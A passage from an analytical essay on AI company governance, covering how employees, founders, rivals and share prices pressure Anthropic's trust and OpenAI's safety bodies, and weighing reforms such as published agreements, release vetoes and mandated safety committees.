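### Employees and founders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have guarded against shareholders but not against "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's profits. Like shareholders, superstakeholders want the company's value to rise, but they can also cripple it by withholding labor or computing power. The standard example is the 2023 letter in which nearly all OpenAI's staff threatened to resign after the board fired Sam Altman. The staff had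 a lot to lose, since OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employee shares around that time.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees now have even more at stake. They hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is about $44 million each on average, though early employees must hold far more than recent hires. If a delayed model cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper.

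The listing could eventually weaken this incentive. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. People who have sold most of their stock have less reason to worry about its price and can afford to resign over a decision they think is reckless.

Founders can also apply pressure by threatening to leave. Investors often back a startup because of the people who run it, and Weiss writes that losing a valuable founder could endanger the company as much as an investor refusing to provide more money. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero.

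Anthropic's founders may be able to end the trust without threatening to leave. NPR reports that the trust can be dissolved with the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Reports from before the listing gave an 85% threshold instead. If NPR's account is complete, any one founder can block dissolution, so outside investors can no longer end the trust against the founders' wishes. But if the Class F share counts towards the majority, the seven founders could end the trust without anyone else's support.

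Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that the founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay an advanced model for more tests. Such an alliance could weaken the trustees' influence even if the trust were never abolished, because trustees who expected to lose might decide not to start the dispute.

### Rivals and the share price

Customers can switch AI companies quickly, so a company that pauses can lose sales within weeks. Mowshowitz describes a mild version of this in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality and the company struggled against OpenAI and others. Its revenue still grew by about 45% over three months, which counted as a disappointment. A deliberate delay could have a similar effect.

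Competition can also weaken a product's safeguards. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that Anthropic and OpenAI had taught their models to be more careful about dangerous questions. She asked whether they would reconsider some of those limits when faced with openly available Chinese models that answer almost anything.

The share price is a daily public measure of how investors see a company's safety decisions. Tallarita expects the price to react when a safety decision hurts profits, which would give investors a reason to press for a change. Investors can also react strongly to signs that a company is falling behind. According to the Harvard note, Samsung lost more than $120 billion in value amid concerns that it was losing the AI race.

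Anthropic's investors cannot turn that displeasure into votes against the founders. But a lower share price would reduce employees' wealth and the value of the shares the founders have promised to give away, and it would make raising money by selling stock more expensive. Axios suggested before the listing that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a PBC. If they did, they paid less to account for the risk that directors will give up profit, so they have less reason to complain when it happens.

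### How xAI dropped its public-benefit status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how little benefit-corporation status protects by itself. Musk formed xAI in March 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the PBC. By May 9, 2024, xAI had ended that status, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. About ten weeks before May 9, Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

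It is unclear why xAI dropped its public-benefit status, so the case is not good evidence that commercial pressure forced the change. It does show that a company can drop the status without the public noticing for more than a year. xAI had no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation to object.

### Is drift towards profit inevitable?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders $10 a share more than the market price and plans to raise profits by cutting safety tests. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. They might dislike the plan but accept the offer, reasoning that their shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this may cut the tests themselves to keep the bidder away.

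Hart and Zingales suggest three defences: commitments in the charter, shares with unequal votes, and a board that is hard to remove, like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic has a version of each, so a hostile bidder could not win control by buying ordinary shares.

The Harvard note accepts that such defences weaken shareholders but doubts that they stop drift, because employees and suppliers push the company in the same direction as shareholders do. According to Fried and Reiter, the note concludes that drift may be "inevitable". They also quote Tallarita's 2023 view that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive", given how much cash AI companies need. Weiss suggests that these structures may work better as public relations than as a way to enforce safety.

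Skilled employees can use their value to press for caution as well as profit, so the argument about them is less one-sided than the note implies. A group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic because they wanted a company with a stronger commitment to safety. If many of Anthropic's own researchers would resign over a reckless release, the difficulty of replacing them would protect the mission, and the trustees would have powerful allies. These employees do have power, as the superstakeholder theory holds, but share ownership alone does not determine how they will use it.

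The argument that these structures can withstand commercial pressure starts with the founders' votes. Investors who know they cannot replace the board have to sell or wait, and those who wait may accept lower profits for some years. Many Danish foundation-owned companies have done well without investors in charge, though their foundations usually want profits too. Anthropic's large cash reserves also let it refuse a customer or postpone a product without having to raise money the next month.

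Legal protection for directors probably adds less, since directors of ordinary companies already have most of it. Weiss adds that investors in startups rarely sue over such decisions because suing would damage their reputations. In a sale of the company, where legal protection matters most, the founders' votes already give Anthropic a strong defense.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI gave up revenue

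Anthropic has turned down business at least three times:

- **September 2025:** It stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. Dario Amodei later said that cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue.
- **February 2026:** It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon had threatened to cancel its contract.
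- **April 2026:** It kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities.

All three decisions came before April 14, 2026, when the trust's directors first held a majority of the board. The trustees may have given useful advice, but they did not have the votes to force any of them. The executives' own views are a better explanation. Amodei had long argued for keeping advanced AI from China's government, and he publicly defended refusing the Pentagon.

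The decisions also had commercial benefits, which make their net cost hard to measure. Giving up revenue does not always reduce profit, because customers who worry about security may trust a company that limits a dangerous model, and some researchers may prefer to work for one that refuses certain military uses.

The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested are better evidence that a formal body can slow a company down, though their cost in revenue is unknown. Altman gave up capital, at least for a while, when he postponed the stock market listing, but that was an executive's decision rather than a formal body's.

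None of these cases shows what would happen if executives wanted to release a model and the guardians did not. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The promise is encouraging if he keeps it, but it depends on Amodei himself, whom the trust might one day have to overrule.

### If rivals do not hold back

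Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because "unguarded" companies will rush to take the opportunities that guarded ones give up. If Anthropic refuses to sell a model that helps plan cyberattacks and a competitor sells an equally capable one the next day, the public is no safer and Anthropic has less money for safety research.

The argument is weaker when rivals need time to catch up. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model can break into common software, and competitors are six months behind. Limiting access would give software makers six months to repair the flaws. Those repairs would still help if a competitor then released its own model to everyone. A company near the front can therefore do more good by holding back than one that is trailing. Anthropic usually gives this as its reason for staying near the front.

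That reasoning can justify almost any speed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" by using AI to improve AI. He also concludes that Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic had already changed its pause commitment in February. Its trustees could accept all this without neglecting their duties, since they might reasonably think that a weaker Anthropic would make the world more dangerous.

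Altman described competition between AI developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and urged more caution, according to NPR. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to pace their work on the most advanced models. The most direct attempt by either company to limit a race is still the promise in the OpenAI Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI.

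These structures can still help a company support rules that would apply to the whole industry. An ordinary board might oppose a law requiring outside tests because it would slow sales. A board whose majority does not answer to investors could more easily support the law, and the company would be at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to follow it too.

### What reforms would fix and what they would cost

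The easiest reform is to publish the agreements. Until Anthropic published its trust agreement, outsiders relied on charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had shared in an online folder, where Willison found them. OpenAI could still publish the contract that gives its safety committee power over releases. Publication would let employees, journalists and officials notice if the company broke or weakened the terms. It has few drawbacks, apart from showing opponents exactly whose support they need. However, it would not give the guardians any new power.

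Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus about risks to the public. This would address a gap, because securities law focuses on harm to investors. But lawyers might fill the new prospectus with vague warnings, as they often do in prospectuses for investors. It would be more useful if the company had to report specific facts, such as which models it delayed and which tests they failed.

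A direct veto over releases would do more, because Anthropic's trustees could stop a model without relying on their directors. The main objection is that the trustees may lack the expertise to use it well. Weiss distinguishes between directors who ignore a danger because ignoring it is profitable and directors who fail to recognise it, and warns that independent guardians may be worse than the founders at recognising it. Trustees without an alignment specialist could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. A veto that lasted 60 days and required written reasons would limit the harm from mistakes and give the board time to reconsider. A veto over releases would not prevent harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

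**Independent staff** would help with competence. Ten engineers at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The trustees would need a guaranteed budget, because staff whose funding depends on executives may hesitate to criticise them. Finding good people would be harder, since AI companies can offer them stock worth far more than a salary. Weiss suggests that several startups could share the cost of professional guardians. That would suit smaller companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI would be reluctant to show unreleased models to people who also worked with a competitor.

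**Public enforcement** would let the state act when a PBC neglects the public. Nobody outside the company can now sue over that neglect. Delaware could let its attorney general enforce the balancing requirement, or require companies above a certain size to accept conditions like OpenAI's. States can already act on other grounds, and NPR reported in November 2026 that California was suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But the balancing requirement is so vague that an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. Elected officials may also act for political reasons, as Pennsylvania's did when Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company. If Delaware became much stricter than other states, companies might move or start elsewhere, as xAI did in Nevada.

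Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require **a safety committee** on the board of every AI startup. They regard the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as full of conflicts and prefer a common rule to relying on each founder's design. A common rule would reduce the advantage of companies that have no guardians. It might change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have safety committees. At other companies, shareholders would usually elect the committee's members and could replace those who delayed too many products.

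The requirement would burden small startups most, since they might have to recruit a safety expert to the board before they had a product. A threshold based on computing power or revenue would avoid most of that burden. Covering every competitor would be harder. Company law in the United States is mostly state law, so an amendment in Delaware would cover Anthropic and OpenAI but not a competitor incorporated in Nevada or China. Congress could pass a law covering every American company, but Chinese developers could still release whatever the committees held back.
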